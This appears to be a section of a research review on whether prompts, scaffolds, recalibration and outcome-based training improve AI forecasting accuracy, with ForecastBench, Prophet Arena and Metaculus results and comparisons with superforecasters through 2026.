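The study tested every prompt on the same questions, which is one clear strength of its design. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared 12 versions of a forecasting system on 400 later ForecastBench questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between the versions for only 2.7%. Comparing prompts on the same questions removes much of the variation that comes from the questions.

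Some ForecastBench questions provide little information about forecasting skill. Many of the benchmark's questions ask whether a stock price or an economic indicator will be higher on a later date. Murphy found that no method did better than chance on stock prices, and that 18 of the 36 economic series were effectively random walks, whose next move is close to a coin flip. The 2025 study drew on the same two sources, with questions that resolved within weeks.

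No prompt can improve on a 50% forecast for a coin flip, so including such questions reduces the average gain from a better prompt. If half the questions were coin flips, a prompt that improved the score by 0.02 on the rest would show an average gain of only 0.01. Coin flips also dominate the average score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a set of 50 coin flips and 50 rare events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly and gives 50% for every coin flip still scores 0.125.

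Bold forecasts also score worse than cautious ones on coin flips, where a forecast of p adds (p − 0.5)² to the expected Brier score. The average of this penalty can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations. If all 100 questions had been coin flips, the Bayesian prompt would have scored 0.027 worse than the control because its forecasts were more spread out. It actually scored 0.025 worse. The questions can't all have been coin flips, since the models scored better than 0.25, but the harm from this prompt may be largely due to the choice of questions. Chain of Thought would have scored 0.017 worse than the control on the same assumption but actually scored 0.016 better, so bolder forecasts can improve accuracy if the reasoning behind them is good enough.

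The models in the study got no news or background text, so a prompt that helps a model weigh evidence was unlikely to show much benefit. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who asks a chatbot a question without providing background or using search.

The published statistics also apply to models from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that the best AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecaster median (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Newer models may gain less from being told to consider base rates if they already do so unprompted, or more if they are better at following the advice. The 2025 data can't show which is true.

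## Later tests of prompts, and what has raised accuracy instead

Since the 2025 study, researchers have tested prompts on newer models, usually with news or economic data included. Most rewordings changed accuracy very little. The main evidence that prompts can help comes from an automated search by Metaculus, but that evidence weakened when Metaculus tried the winning prompt on live questions.

### Rewordings and personas

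Prophet Arena is a benchmark of live questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used 100 of its events to test how much their prompt affected accuracy. They wrote a shorter and a longer version, had the model Grok 4 write another, and gave each version to five models. The table shows the Brier scores. For the last column, the researchers asked each model ten times for a Yes or No and used the share of Yes answers as the forecast.

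| Model | Original | Shorter | Longer | Rewritten | Ten Yes/No answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.231 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.241 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.180 | 0.178 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.192 | 0.199 | 0.195 | 0.267 |

No rewording changed a score by more than 0.010. But this is a narrow test, because the versions differed in length and phrasing, not in the forecasting method they recommended. Prophet Arena also shows the models the current market price, and advice about reasoning is less useful to a model that can rely on that price.

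Replacing the request for a probability with repeated Yes/No questions did far more damage, worsening the scores by 0.05 to 0.07. This is probably because a model that would put an event at 70% answers Yes almost every time, which turns its forecast into one near 100%. Yang and colleagues point out that ten answers can only produce multiples of 10%, but rounding a forecast to the nearest 10% adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score on average, too little to explain most of the loss.

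Personas also brought no measurable gain in a test on economic forecasts. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which covers inflation, growth and unemployment. They gave it 2,368 descriptions of economists to imitate, along with the bank's latest press release and recent data. For comparison, they collected 100 forecasts per round without a persona.

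One reason may be that the personas hardly changed the answers. For inflation in the current year, the human experts' forecasts typically had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.03 across the personas. However, Iadisernia and Camassa cite a study of the equivalent US survey, by Hansen and colleagues, in which removing personas modelled on the survey's actual participants did reduce accuracy. GPT-4o's memory also complicates the European results, since only six of the 50 rounds took place after its training data ended.

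### Metaculus's automated search

*Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (Wilson, 2025) describes a much more thorough search for a good prompt. For each model, a program started from Metaculus's standard prompt and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 25 alternatives based on web research. The program tested them on 112 questions with current news articles attached, then had Gemini edit and combine the best five into 25 more. After 100 prompts, Wilson tested the leading ones on 230 new questions.

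The standard prompt was already good. It has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and it includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This made it harder for the search to improve on than the bare request that Schoenegger and colleagues used as their control.

The questions were still open, so Wilson scored each forecast against the Metaculus crowd's forecast instead of the outcome. If the crowd says c and the model says p, the score is:

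100 × [c(1 + log₂ p) + (1 − c)(1 + log₂(1 − p))]

Higher scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0, and a model that matched the crowd on every test question would have averaged 38.8. The table shows the averages with 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | Standard prompt | Optimized prompt 1 | Optimized prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 ± 7.96 | 0.40 ± 7.09 | 11.72 ± 4.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 ± 6.28 | 21.53 ± 4.02 | 19.72 ± 4.27 |
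| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 ± 3.90 | 16.28 ± 6.63 | 18.11 ± 3.52 |

The small model GPT-4.1-nano gained 18 points from the better of its two new prompts, and GPT-4.1 gained up to 6.5. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did slightly worse with both of its new prompts. The two prompts for GPT-4.1, which have the model argue as opposing teams, also beat the standard prompt on GPT-4.1-nano and on OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, but did worse than it on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Prompts that help one company's models may therefore not suit another's.

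GPT-4.1-nano's gain may come more from avoiding confident errors than from forecasting skill. With the standard prompt, the model scored below 0, so it would have done better by answering 50% every time. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors heavily. If the crowd's forecast is 30% and the model's is 95%, the score is −205. Replacing about 20 such answers with 50% would raise the average over 230 questions by 18 points, as much as the whole gain.

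Many of the 100 candidate prompts did clearly worse than the standard prompt, and they scored low again on the test questions.

### The same prompt in live forecasting

Metaculus then entered GPT-4.1 in its autumn 2025 tournament with both prompts. This time the optimized prompt did worse. It averaged +2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, compared with +4.71 for the standard prompt. Metaculus (2026) reports these results in *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of its own experiments and other research.

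The scoring method could explain the reversal. The search rewarded a model for agreeing with the crowd, even when the crowd was wrong. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 60% chance but its true probability is 90%. A model that forecasts 90% gets −42 in the search, while one that copies the crowd gets +3. If forecasts were scored on outcomes, the first model would average 53 and the second 20. Wilson's test on new questions couldn't reveal this problem because it used the same scoring method.

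The crowd's forecast may also be out of date if few people have revisited the question, so a model can lose points for making good use of today's news. Another possible reason is that the search used a single forecast per question, whereas Metaculus's bots normally combine five. If a prompt helps mainly by making single forecasts less erratic, combining several would provide much of that benefit anyway.

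The live results are also inconclusive about whether the optimized prompt helps. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Metaculus, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 with the optimized prompt came seventh among 65 bots run by Metaculus in the spring 2026 tournament. It averaged 6.84 points, just ahead of a bot using the much newer GPT-5.2 (6.47). No GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt appears in the top twelve. The 95% interval for the score of 6.84 runs from 3.10 to 10.57, so the two-point deficit in autumn could easily be due to chance.

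### Bayesian prompts and Bayesian processes

Like the Bayesian prompt in the 2025 study, Bayesian prompts in later tests did poorly. Wilson noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names tended to score below the standard prompt, and Metaculus saw the same in its follow-up, though both observations rest on few prompts. The models in these later tests had news articles to work with, so a lack of new information can't fully explain the low scores. Counting the same evidence repeatedly still could, because several articles about one event often report the same few facts.

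Yet Murphy's forecasting system, which performs strongly on ForecastBench questions, is built around updating. The model keeps a written record of its beliefs and revises it as it searches the web. If the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill by June, the model might begin at 40%, then move to 55% after checking the timetable and finding that a vote is scheduled. It could then search for the governing party's position, which is now the main uncertainty.

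A model that does all its updating in a single answer can't bring in new facts as it goes. When a system searches while it forecasts, each revision can use facts it has just found, and the written record makes it easier to see which facts it has already taken into account. The success of such a system is therefore no reason to expect much from adding the word "Bayesian" to a prompt.

### Newer models and better scaffolds

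Metaculus has used nearly the same prompt for its own bots since 2024, so comparing them shows the effect of the model. Its GPT-4o bot came fourth in the tournament for the third quarter of 2024. By the first quarter of 2025 it had dropped to 44th, second to last, while the bot using o1 came first. Metaculus (2025) concluded in *Q1 AI Benchmark Results* that prompts and other additions help, but that the model matters more.

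Once most competitors were using the latest models, their scores began to differ because of the rest of their systems. A scaffold is a program around a model that makes it search, forecast several times and combine or adjust the results. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat Metaculus's simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold raises scores as much as around nine months of progress in models.

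The largest measured effect of search comes from the AIA Forecaster, a system whose agents decide what to look up next based on what they have found. According to Metaculus, removing search in a live test made the system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. The full system scored 0.100 on 64 live market questions. If both figures come from the same test, the score without search was about 0.36, far worse than the 0.25 that results from answering 50% every time. The system's developers also found that iterative search beats a single round of retrieval.

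Averaging forecasts helps when they differ, because the Brier score of the average forecast equals the average of the separate scores minus the variance of the forecasts. If two models say 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is lower by the variance of 0.01.

By the same formula, averaging over rewordings or personas helps little because their answers are nearly identical. When Yang and colleagues averaged the forecasts from their four prompts, the average was about as good as the best single prompt. Developers get more varied forecasts by combining models from different companies, but adding weak forecasters can reduce accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots together nearly matched a team of professional forecasters, scoring −0.26, while all 274 bots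 together scored −12.08.

**Recalibration.** A developer can also correct a model's habits after it has answered. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts each probability p into log-odds and applies the same straight-line formula to all of them:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p))

The developer chooses a and b to fit questions that have resolved. Setting a below 0 corrects a lean towards Yes, and setting b above 1 corrects underconfidence by moving forecasts further from 50%. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, for example, 70% becomes 78%. On yes-or-no questions from two Metaculus tournaments, this adjustment improved the bots' Brier score by an average of 0.016 (p = 0.0005).

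That is about as much as the best prompts gained in the 2025 study, where prompts that lowered the forecasts also tended to do better. Recalibration can make such a shift directly, by an amount based on past results, without the side effects of new wording. But it adds no information, and as long as b is positive, it keeps the events in the same order from least to most likely.

**Training on outcomes.** Developers can instead train the model itself on questions that were resolved after its training data ended. The training program scores each forecast against the outcome and adjusts the model towards the kinds of answers that score well. Several teams, including Turtel and colleagues, have used this approach. Metaculus reports that Foresight-32B, which was trained this way, had a Brier score of 0.179 on held-out Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for the much larger Qwen3-235B with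 prompting alone. Similar training by the forecasting company Mantic raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on the scale where a 50% forecast gets 0. These tests used past questions, and in most published work the trained models still fell short of the best general models of their time.

### Base rates in winning bots

After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, those who said they calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously, which is also a piece of superforecasting advice, tended to score higher (r = 0.38, p = 0.032). About 40% of the top 15 reported doing this, compared with 7% of the lower half.

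In a group this small, those percentages amount to roughly six bots against one. The survey also covered many other features, so some correlations of this size would probably appear by chance. Careful developers may also do several useful things at once. Even if base rates are the cause, calculating one from data differs from telling a model to consider it, because a bot that looks up how often a central bank has cut interest rates at similar meetings starts from an actual figure.

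### How AI forecasters compare with people in late 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system came from Cassi AI, which has models write sub-questions, search for news and make several forecasts, then uses another model to produce a final answer. A test of whether superforecasters were more accurate gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for those of xAI and Google DeepMind. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

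Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). The superforecasters had last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would compare on later ones. They had also worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas superforecasting normally involves discussion and updating. The institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

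Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system that copies prices can get an excellent score, but its accuracy would come from the traders, and it would be of little help on a question with no market.

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. The table shows the average score per question of a team of the best bots against the team of professionals. A score below 0 means the professionals did better.

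| Tournament | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson published the summer result on 1 December 2026. The remaining gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), so either side could have a small lead. The change since 2025 is much larger than prompt wording could plausibly explain, and Metaculus's standard prompt stayed nearly the same throughout.

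Individual comparisons still slightly favour people. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. However, Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He thinks the specialised systems are only about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. He is unsure how well they handle less familiar tasks, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.
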